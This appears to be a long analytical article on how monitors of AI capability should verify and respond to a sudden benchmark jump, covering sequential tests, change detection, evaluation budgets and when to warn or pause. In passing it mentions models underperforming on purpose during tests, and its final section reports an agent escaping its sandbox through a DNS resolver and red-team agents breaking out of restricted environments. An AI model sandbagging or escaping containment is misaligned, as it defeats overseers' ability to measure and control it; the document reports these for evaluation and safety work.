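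Asking for access early can save more time than rearranging the checks. Suppose the replication needs the developer's permission, which takes seven days to negotiate. If the monitor asks on day one, the replication can start after 7 days and finish after 17, compared with 23 if the monitor waits until the held-out task check has passed. However, at the 50% base rate, the monitor would withdraw the request a day later a little over a quarter of the time because the transcripts showed an obvious fault. These withdrawals could annoy the developer, a problem that standing access agreements would avoid.

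Developers already work in stages. In the progression the Frontier Model Forum describes, they first compare the model with earlier ones, which is mostly automated and takes days. They then test specific skills that experts consider bottlenecks to serious harm, such as laboratory troubleshooting. These tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The last and most expensive stage simulates a large part of an attack, for example in an uplift trial with novices. Developers may run some stages in parallel. The Forum says that a significant jump in a risky area may warrant immediate investigation, and that some developers have begun to build dashboards that show jumps during training.

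### Diagnosing a failure

A failed check is often due more to the test than to the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. Many agents recover from such errors, so 40% is not the share of scores that are wrong. But new held-out tasks, written in a hurry and run for the first time, are likely to have more of these faults than an established benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for more testing, because the setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

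A version of the ratio rule applies to searching for the cause. Agnetis and colleagues note that if exactly one of several causes is to blame, the search takes the least effort on average when the causes are examined in increasing order of the effort each takes to check divided by its probability. A monitor would normally start by checking whether the model refused tasks or ran out of tokens, since both are common and the transcripts show them.

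If delay also has a price, it pays to examine several causes at once. In the model of Loch and colleagues, with $N$ candidates, a cost $c$ for each test and a cost $c_\tau$ for each round of waiting, the best number of batches is the whole-number part of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2cN}{c_\tau}},$$

minus one, because the formula counts an empty batch at the end. Suppose there are six equally likely causes, each takes a day and \$1,000 to examine, and a day's delay also costs \$1,000. The formula gives three batches, and the best plan is to examine three causes on the first day, two on the second and one on the third, stopping when the culprit turns up. This costs about \$5,800 on average, including the delay. Examining them all at once or one at a time would cost \$7,000. The assumption of a single cause is often false for AI tests, so these numbers are only a guide to how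 the work should be divided.

Diagnosing failed checks can also let artefacts through if the monitor reruns every failed check until it passes. If an artefact gets two independent attempts at the held-out test, its chance of passing at least once rises from 15% to 28%, while a real jump's chance rises only from 90% to 99%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 6 to 3.6. The monitor should decide in advance which faults justify a rerun, such as a broken environment or a token limit that cut off the model, and should also run an older model on the repaired test. If the diagnosis finds no fault within the time limit, the failure should count in full.

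### What changes for each kind of monitor

A developer can add a search of the training data and a comparison of checkpoints to the first stage, since neither needs outside permission. The developer also has the most to gain from acting before it has the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, even if it has not yet formally decided. That work then runs in parallel with the remaining checks.

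An outside evaluator with an access window has to finish the checks that need the model before the window closes, whatever their ratios. Regrading and most of the transcript reading can wait if the evaluator is allowed to keep the records. With three working days, a sensible plan is to read a handful of transcripts on the first morning, to catch a broken setup, and spend the rest of the time running held-out and reworded tasks. The evaluator needs to have written those tasks beforehand.

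Some evaluators may soon spend less time negotiating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The pilot has protocols for setting the scope, resolving disputes and publishing results. Its stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so it may not help someone who wants to confirm a capability jump. But an evaluator already working on site under agreed terms could start a new check much faster than one who must first negotiate.

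Outsiders with public access usually have more time than money, so the classical series suits them better. The developer has often published only a score, so their first step is to run the benchmark themselves, which repeats the test and produces transcripts to read. Several groups can also divide the slow checks between them. The checks then finish as quickly as in a parallel plan without any one group paying for all of them, and the replication is more independent.

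A regulator may be able to demand access to a model instead of asking for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models. But the regulator has to justify the burden its checks impose.

### The case for proportionate evaluation

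European law requires such a justification, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what that could mean for AI tests. The article appeared in *Science* after workshops held by the European AI Office, and several of the Office's staff co-wrote it in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it gives useful information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes computing and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

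Their example is a model that might help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the pieces of code where the testers planted flaws. If the result raises concern, the regulator could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work but requires setting up several systems. CyberGym has a larger and more varied collection of flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

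The easy test comes first because a model that clearly can't exploit a flaw when shown where it is will probably not manage it in a large, unfamiliar codebase. Passing proves much less, since a real attacker gets no such hint. Most weak models therefore need only the easy test, and the regulator can concentrate on the few models that pass. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Flash-HELM, which applies a similar idea to rankings, with inexpensive runs for every model and detailed ones only for the top candidates.

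The weakness of starting with an easy test is that a capable model may fail it and never take a harder one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of dangerously capable models fail the easy screen and that the harder tests detect 95% of the rest. The whole procedure then detects about 86% of the capable models. If refusals, a poor harness or a small budget raise the screen's failure rate to 40%, the procedure detects only 57%. Better versions of BountyBench and CyberGym would barely improve that figure, because the missed models never take those tests. Because newer models gain more from large budgets, a simple screen like HonestCyberEval could well become less reliable as models improve.

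Mougan and colleagues guard against part of this. They would stop testing only if the model failed convincingly and unambiguously, and would move to harder tests if the first results were inconclusive or the benchmark was saturated. They also cite the precautionary principle to argue that testing should continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. But weak elicitation can still produce an unambiguous failure.

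The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a stronger safeguard. Developers who sign it agree to run light evaluations at set points in a model's life, to widen or deepen the assessment depending on the results, and to carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. A reassuring light test can therefore delay the full assessment but not replace it. OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include expert testing and laboratory studies. If a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, the company's safety advisers may recommend no further action. The framework also calls for periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. Sending a random sample of low-scoring models to the harder tests would be a good way to do that, because it would show how many capable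 models the automated tests miss.

Mougan and colleagues propose using the easy screen only for models with no stronger sign of risk. An unexplained 20-point jump on a relevant benchmark is a stronger sign, so the monitor can skip the screen. The monitor should use the first day to rule out explanations that are quick to check, and then go straight to the hard tests.

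## When to stop collecting test results

Results from a held-out test arrive a few at a time, and a monitor may want to stop as soon as they look convincing. Suppose the model solves 9 of the first 12 tasks. If its true success rate were still 40%, it would solve 9 or more only 1.5% of the time. Stopping there would let the monitor skip the other 38 of the 50 tasks, but the 1.5% figure is correct only if the monitor had planned from the start to run exactly 12.

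### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Each time a tester checks the results, the score has another chance to exceed the threshold by luck, and a tester who stops the first time it does won't see it fall back. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates this effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments and repeat the usual 5% significance test after each new group of patients.

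| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

At a 5% significance threshold, ten unrelated tests would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Testing the same growing data set ten times gives a lower rate because the tests share most of their results. But the chance of a false positive keeps rising with each additional test, so a tester who is willing to go on forever will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models.

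*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The tester decides in advance how many times to check the results and sets a stricter threshold than 5% for each check, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. With five checks, the paper's version requires a p-value below about 1.6% each time. In recorded results from 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the computing. However, the experiments add examples 100 at a time, and a 50-task agent benchmark would run out during the first batch.

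### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which lets testers check the evidence after every result. It works as follows in the invented case, where all the numbers are illustrative.

1. The monitor states two possible success rates, 40% if there was no jump and 60% if there was.
2. It chooses how often it will accept each mistake. Here the false-alarm rate is $\alpha = 5\%$ and the miss rate is $\beta = 10\%$.
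3. These rates set two limits for the likelihood ratio, $A = (1-\beta)/\alpha = 18$ and $B = \beta/(1-\alpha) \approx 0.105$.
4. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each failure by $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$.
5. If the ratio reaches 18, the monitor stops and concludes that the success rate has risen. If it falls to 0.105, the monitor stops and concludes that it has not. Otherwise the model attempts another task.

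A failure cancels a success, so the monitor only has to track the lead, meaning successes minus failures. A lead of 7 gives a ratio of $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$, just short of the required 18. The test therefore ends when successes are 8 ahead or failures are 6 ahead. After 9 successes in 12 tasks, the lead is 6, so the monitor has to keep testing.

Wald also showed how to estimate the average length of the test. The expected total of the logarithms at the end equals the average change per task times the expected number of tasks $N$. If the jump is real,

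$$E[N] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\ln A + \beta \ln B}{0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.4 \ln (2/3)} = \frac{2.376}{0.0811} \approx 29.$$

With no jump, the same method gives about 25. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about

$$\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.24}{0.2^2} \approx 52 \text{ tasks}.$$

The 29 is slightly too low because Wald's formula assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, but the lead changes in whole steps. The exact results for a lead of 8 or a deficit of 6 are below.

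| True success rate (illustrative) | Chance of declaring a jump | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 43% | 48 |
| 55% | 74% | 44 |
| 60% | 92% | 34 |

The test now averages 34 tasks instead of 29, but its error rate is lower than required. A fixed-size test with the same error rate would need about 61 tasks, so this test still uses more than 40% fewer tasks on average.

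Checking the likelihood ratio after every task does no harm because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If there was no jump, each task multiplies the ratio by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6. Since $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 2/3 = 1$, its expected value stays the same. A gambler who starts a fair game with \$1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever holding \$18. Likewise, if there was no jump, the ratio has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever reaching 18, whether the monitor checks it after every task or runs ten tasks overnight and looks only in the morning.

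In the middle rows of the table, where the true rate lies between the two stated rates, the test takes longest, and at 50% it is about equally likely to reach either verdict. A true rate in that range is quite likely in practice, because a score that attracts attention usually includes some luck. Even if the true rate is 60%, the test is still undecided after 50 tasks about 18% of the time. The monitor should therefore set a maximum number of tasks in advance and, if the test is still undecided by then, report the likelihood ratio so far without forcing a verdict.

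The count also has to start from zero on fresh tasks. The original 30 successes in 50 gave a lead of 10, but the monitor flagged that score because it was high. The tasks also need to be in random order. If the easy ones came first, an ordinary model could solve eight in a row and pass the test within the hour.

Whether stopping early is worth the trouble depends on how much each task costs. If 50 tasks cost \$163, running 18 fewer saves about \$59, and a monitor may as well run them all at once. If each held-out task costs \$800 to write, needing 18 fewer saves \$14,400. If each task needs an unpublished software flaw costing \$50,000 to \$100,000, the saving is \$0.9 million to \$1.8 million, and the monitor should buy the flaws in small batches.

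### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Another kind of rule ends testing once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that applies this kind of rule during a test. It continually updates a range of plausible success rates for each task and for each combination of model and benchmark. It stops testing once the range is narrower than a set width (5 points by default) or has almost stopped shrinking.

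Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings of about 200 questions with ten attempts each. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. But Pilditch compared the shortened scores with full runs on the same questions, so the results don't show whether those questions represent the ability well.

Estimating a success rate precisely can also take far more tasks than checking whether a jump happened. Measuring a 60% success rate to within 2.5 points either way, with 97% confidence, takes about 1,800 different tasks. Wald's test needs 34 on average because it stops once the results clearly favor one answer. It is slow only when the possibilities are hard to tell apart, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, makes the same point about sequential methods in general.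 Comparing two models of nearly equal ability may take almost the full benchmark.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop delays stopping by treating the range as five times wider than it is, which would be useful in either kind of test. A model that can carry out a dangerous attack on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a tester who stopped after those failures would report that the model can't carry out the attack.

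### Spotting a change in a continuing series

Wald's test applies to one model at one moment. A developer that tests each week's checkpoint on some new tasks gets a continuing series of results, in which the success rate may stay on trend for months and then rise above it at an unknown time. Statisticians call the task of detecting such a change promptly "quickest change detection". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard methods.

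The simplest method is the Shewhart chart, which compares each new observation with a fixed threshold without using earlier ones. Most people who follow AI progress do something similar when they check each new model against the trend line. This catches large jumps quickly but doesn't combine the evidence from several moderately good results in a row.

The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds that evidence up. After each result $X_n$, the monitor updates

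$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln \frac{P(X_n \mid \text{jump})}{P(X_n \mid \text{no jump})}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. In the invented case this again amounts to counting a lead, except that the lead never falls below zero. Without that floor, months of ordinary results would build up a huge deficit, which a model that had really jumped would have to work off before anyone noticed.

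A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so the monitor chooses how long it should run on average before one, a number of tasks $\gamma$. Setting the threshold at $\ln \gamma$ guarantees at least that. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, recounts his 1971 proof that no other method has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. The average delay is then about

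$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = 0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.4 \ln (2/3) \approx 0.081,$$

where $D$ is the average evidence that one task provides after the jump. One false alarm per 1,000 tasks costs a delay of about 85 tasks, and one per 10,000 costs about 114.

These delays come from a limiting formula, which is far too pessimistic in a small example. There, a threshold of $\ln 1{,}000$ requires a lead of 18, which produces a false alarm only about once in 22,000 tasks. A lead of 11 is enough to limit false alarms to one in 1,000 tasks.

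| At most one false alarm per (illustrative) | Delay from the formula | Exact delay with the smallest sufficient lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 85 tasks | 45 tasks |
| 10,000 tasks | 114 tasks | 75 tasks |
| 200,000 tasks | 151 tasks | 110 tasks |

A monitor should therefore calculate or simulate the threshold for its own series. The formula does correctly predict how the delay grows. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 30 tasks to it, whether the starting point is 1,000 or 10,000.

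That slow growth helps when monitoring many series at once, the problem that *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews. If each of 200 charts gives one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, there will be 200 false alarms by the time every chart has covered 1,000 tasks. To reduce that total to one, each chart needs a limit of one false alarm per 200,000 tasks. According to the exact figures, this adds 65 tasks of delay per chart.

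### Few long tasks

AI tests violate most of the assumptions behind these formulas. The most important tasks are scarce, many of them resemble each other, and the "no jump" success rate is a guess.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a shortage of long tasks matters. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but Planned Obsolescence reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. Of the 19 software-engineering tasks in the data that were estimated to take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably. METR's whole suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) says METR had timed people on only five of those. For the rest, METR relied on estimates.

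No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, 66 hours, depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which can respond oddly to changes in the data. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Without the surprising failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

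Running the same tasks again would barely narrow the interval. METR calculates it by drawing random sets of task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. More attempts reduce only the variation between attempts, and they do so slowly because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent.

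Wald's test also becomes unreliable if the monitor counts repeated attempts at a task as separate results. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or always fails a given task, six runs per task would let the lead reach 8 after two solved tasks and raise the false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 21%. The monitor should count each task once, using a single attempt or a fixed rule such as a majority of attempts.

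Similar tasks cause a milder version of this problem. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, the largest with 20 tasks, so a model that masters one technique may start passing many related tasks at once. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A monitor running a sequential test could draw one task from each family before drawing a second from any.

### Changing benchmarks and moving trends

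A CUSUM chart assumes that the success rate was steady before the jump, but AI scores rise even when nothing unusual happens. So the monitor has to chart each result against the trend's prediction for that model, and any error in the prediction builds up as if it were evidence of a jump. Suppose the trend predicts 40% but ordinary progress has already reached 50%. With an alarm set at a lead of 11, the alarm will go off after 132 tasks on average, compared with about 1,230 if the prediction were right. The monitor would have learned that its trend line was out of date, which is useful, but it shouldn't announce that this model had jumped.

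Changing the benchmark can shift the whole series. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, even though the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress over the same period now looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

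Adding GPT-5's new figure to a chart of old ones would have shown about 12 weeks of progress that hadn't happened. The remedy is to restart the chart with older models remeasured on the new tasks, as METR did for 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others partly because companies had withdrawn some of them, so monitors should save results on each task while a model is still available.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute time horizons, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A jump has to be much larger than that to be detectable from the time horizon alone.

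### Two breaks in the trend

Epoch AI reported on 16 April 2026 that AI progress had accelerated, beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 19 months earlier, in September 2024. Others had noticed that reasoning models were better, but Epoch AI wanted to know whether the rate of progress had increased or capabilities had jumped only once.

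Epoch AI refitted its curves each time it added an observation and mainly compared their predictions up to six months ahead. It also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve ranked first. On three of the four measures, the best-fitting curve had both a step and a speed-up.

The evidence for an acceleration is strong, but Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate because several other upward-bending curves also fit individual measures well. WeirdML, the coding test that did not show an acceleration, had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out. The three measures that did show it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve.

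Telling a one-time jump from the start of faster progress requires results from several later models, and more testing of the first one can't replace them. In 2024, a monitor that needed to know the new rate of progress before saying anything would have had to wait many months, but it could have established much sooner that the first models were above the old trend.

The same distinction arose in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) work on cybersecurity. AISI tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded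 both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The fit to past data was therefore stable, but the next two models still broke the trend. A monitor should not assume that a doubling time will last because the range around it is narrow.

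The results clearly put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 above the trend, but more runs on the same tasks would not have shown how far above. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. At that point, a monitor should stop running the old tasks and spend the money on harder ones.

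AISI already had two harder tests, simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one test in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A chart that recorded only new model names would not have shown this improvement over the earlier checkpoint.

### What a tight budget hides

Hard tasks are usually the most expensive, so they are an obvious place to save money. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what this does to an early warning. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale $y$ and take the highest level that a model demonstrates as the estimate of how dangerous it is. The tests have a sensitivity $r(y)$ at each level. If the model's true level is $y_t$, the probability of detecting that it has passed a threshold $y^*$ is

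$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Suppose each unit of $y$ is a doubling of task length and the sensitivity is 1 throughout. The tests then detect the jump 63% of the time when the AI is one doubling past the threshold, and 95% of the time when it is three doublings past. If there are no tests above the threshold, the sensitivity there is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero, however capable the AI becomes. This detection model assumes that tests never exaggerate an ability, so it covers late warnings but not false alarms.

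*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) includes a budget limit in its simulation of AI evaluations. In the data it uses, the cost of having an AI attempt a task roughly doubles when the time a human needs for the task doubles. A full evaluation in the simulation covers tasks ranging from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. If the budget can't cover them all, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.

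Removing the longest tasks saves a lot of money because costs rise exponentially, but it also removes the tasks on which a capability jump would be easiest to see. If the tasks are spread evenly over eight doublings of length, removing the longest eighth saves half the money.

Bova then simulated models whose time horizon doubles every seven months and asked when an evaluator would notice that the horizon had passed $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. One evaluator used a score that gave harder tasks more weight, which Bova regards as close to common practice. Unless it had nearly the full budget, this evaluator noticed late, and the tighter the budget, the more often it missed the crossing entirely, because tasks that nobody ran add nothing to the score. The other evaluator fitted a curve like METR's to the tasks that were run and extended it to longer ones. It detected the crossing at about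 the right time even after large budget cuts.

The second result is probably too favourable to curve fitting. Bova generated the simulated successes from a logistic curve, so a fitted logistic curve was bound to have the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the existing ones, and Opus 4.6's interval shows how uncertain the estimate becomes near the end of the data. Fitting a curve is still better than adding up a score, but it can't fully replace the missing tasks.

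Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it. An evaluator who has to cut costs can also remove some tasks at every level of difficulty. In their model, halving the sensitivity at every level doubles the average gap between a model's true level and the level it demonstrates, from one doubling to two in the example above. This delays the warning, but a large enough jump will still trigger it.

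## When to act before the jump is confirmed

Sometimes it is better to warn first and finish the tests afterwards. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease and the test for it is slow or risky. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for making this choice. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two.

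A monitor with a surprising score can likewise dismiss it, check first or warn now.

### The expected loss of each choice

The calculation needs seven quantities. The values below are illustrative, and all losses are in days of delay, so a false alarm with a loss of 10 is as bad as warning ten days late about a real jump.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the jump is real | varies |
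| $F$ | Cost of a false alarm | 10 |
| $M$ | Loss if the monitor dismisses a real jump | 30 |
| $L$ | Loss per day of delay if the jump is real | 1 |
| $d$ | Days that the check takes | 5 |
| $r$ | Share of artefacts that the check catches | 0.85 |
| $m$ | Share of real jumps that the check wrongly rejects | 0.1 |

The check here is the held-out test, with the pass rates used earlier. If the monitor checks first, 90% of real jumps pass and the warning goes out five days late. The other 10% fail, and the monitor dismisses them. The check catches most artefacts, but 15% get through and cause a false alarm anyway. The expected loss from checking first is therefore

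$$p\,[(1-m)dL + mM] + (1-p)(1-r)F.$$

| Choice (illustrative) | Loss if the jump is real | Loss if it is an artefact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 30 | 0 | $30p$ |
| Check first | 7.5 | 1.5 | $1.5 + 6p$ |
| Warn now | 0 | 10 | $10 - 10p$ |

Dismissing and checking are equally good when $30p = 1.5 + 6p$, which gives $p = 6.25\%$. Checking and warning are equally good when $1.5 + 6p = 10 - 10p$, which gives $p = 53\%$. So the monitor should dismiss the score below about 6%, check between 6% and 53%, and warn above 53%. In general, the upper limit is the probability at which the odds of a real jump are

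$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{rF}{(1-m)dL + mM}.$$

The numerator is the false-alarm harm that the check prevents when the jump is an artefact. The denominator is the harm that the check causes when the jump is real, by delaying the warning or wrongly dismissing the jump.

At $p = 50\%$ the expected losses are 15 for dismissing, 4.5 for checking and 5 for warning. Dismissing is clearly wrong, but the other two are so close that a small omission from the formula can erase the difference. The formula ignores the price of the check, for example. If spending about \$41,000 to write 50 held-out tasks is as bad for the monitor as half a day of delay, warning at once is as good as checking first.

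Warning immediately also makes more sense when a warning loses value faster. If each day of delay reduces its value by 2 instead of 1, the upper limit falls from 53% to about 41%, so a monitor who is 50% confident should no longer wait five days. The lower limit rises slightly, to 8%, because a late warning is now worth less.

Some checks take so long that they are never worth waiting for. As $d$ grows, the two limits move towards each other, and they meet when

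$$d = \frac{(r-m)M}{(1-m)L},$$

or 25 days in this example. A monitor who has only a slower check of the same quality should choose between warning and dismissing straight away. Warning is then better if $p$ is above $F/(F+M)$, which is 25%. An uplift trial, at several months, falls well outside this limit.

### One day of reading

Reading the transcripts takes one day. If they look clean, $p$ rises from the 50% base rate to about 66%. Warning then has an expected loss of 3.4, compared with 5.4 for waiting five more days for the held-out test, so the monitor should warn and keep testing.

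If the transcripts look suspicious, $p$ drops to 9%, which is still above the lower limit, so the monitor should run the held-out test before dismissing the score. The whole plan is to read the transcripts, warn if they pass, and otherwise run the held-out test. Its expected loss at the outset is about 3.6, compared with 5 for warning immediately and 4.5 for waiting for the held-out test alone.

With a 10% base rate, the same clean transcripts raise $p$ only to 17%, and the monitor should wait for the held-out test. Suspicious transcripts lower $p$ to 1%, and the monitor can drop the case. The missing base rate therefore determines whether the warning goes out after one day or after six.

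A check can also be pointless because neither result would change what the monitor does. A National Academies report on medical tests gives the example of a patient whose probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would treat the patient either way, so the test isn't worth doing for diagnosis.

The independent replication has this problem in the invented case. At the 50% base rate, a failed replication after two passes would still leave $p$ at 62%, which is high enough for a warning. The replication can still help the monitor decide how confident the warning should sound, but it gives no reason to delay the warning. At the 10% base rate, a failure would leave $p$ at only 15%, so the result could change the decision. But waiting ten days for it makes sense only if $p$ is below 37%, and after the two passes $p$ is already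 56%.

### What the monitor is deciding to do

So far "warning" has meant a public warning, but there are other ways to act. Telling a few experts in confidence does little damage if the jump turns out to be an artefact, though it also prevents less harm if the jump is real. Pausing training may prevent more harm than any announcement, but it is far more expensive. The next table repeats the calculation for four actions, with the same held-out test as the check. All the numbers are illustrative.

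| Action | $F$ | $M$ | $L$ | Check first above | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a few experts | 0.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 2% | 22% |
| Hold a release for a month | 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 4% | 40% |
| Warn the public | 10 | 30 | 1 | 6% | 53% |
| Pause training | 40 | 60 | 2 | 12% | 69% |

Here $M$ and $L$ are the losses that each particular action would have prevented. A monitor who works at a developer and starts with $p$ at 50% should tell the experts and hold the release on the day the score comes in. The public warning can go out once a day of clean transcripts has raised $p$ to 66%. The pause should wait for the held-out test, where a pass would raise $p$ to 92%. An outside evaluator can't hold a release or pause anything itself, but it can tell people with the authority to do so.

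Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, makes a similar division without the arithmetic. If quick measures with small downsides would cut a risk to a low level, developers can take them as soon as the risk seems "even somewhat plausible". Measures with large downsides should reduce the expected damage by enough to outweigh those downsides, including the delay to useful applications of AI, a standard he calls a high bar.

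The actions in the table also affect each other. Suppose holding the release halves the daily loss from a late public warning, because fewer people can misuse an unreleased model. The limit for warning the public then rises from 53% to 62%. Taking a less disruptive action early therefore gives the monitor more time to check before taking a more disruptive one.

#### Actions that can be undone

An action is reversible if stopping it more or less restores the earlier situation. A developer who holds a release and then lifts the hold has lost some sales and time but still has the model. The loss grows each day, so if it is 3 for a month's hold, it is 0.1 per day and 0.5 for a hold that lasts only as long as the five-day check.

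This lets the developer act while checking. Each day of holding the release causes a loss of 0.1 and prevents an expected loss of $0.5p$. Holding is worthwhile if $0.5p > 0.1$, so the limit drops from 40% to 20%. The length of the check cancels out, so the limit stays the same if the check overruns, as checks often do.

Publishing the details of how a model carries out an attack is irreversible. So is releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, so carrying on as planned can be the irreversible choice. If a release is due tomorrow, waiting one more day to act causes a much larger loss than usual, and a constant $L$ understates it. A short hold makes most sense just before a release.

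A hold can also be partial. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" while giving some users access. A partial hold gives up less than a full one and lets the developer learn from real use, but it leaves some of the risk in place.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more disruptive action at the higher capability threshold. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

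### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

Pausing training is less drastic than it sounds, since OpenAI did it twice within three months and resumed both times. The second pause is better documented. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) explains that on 20 September 2026 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot during a test of information search. It did so through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to attack the system again to look for others, before resuming.

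Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

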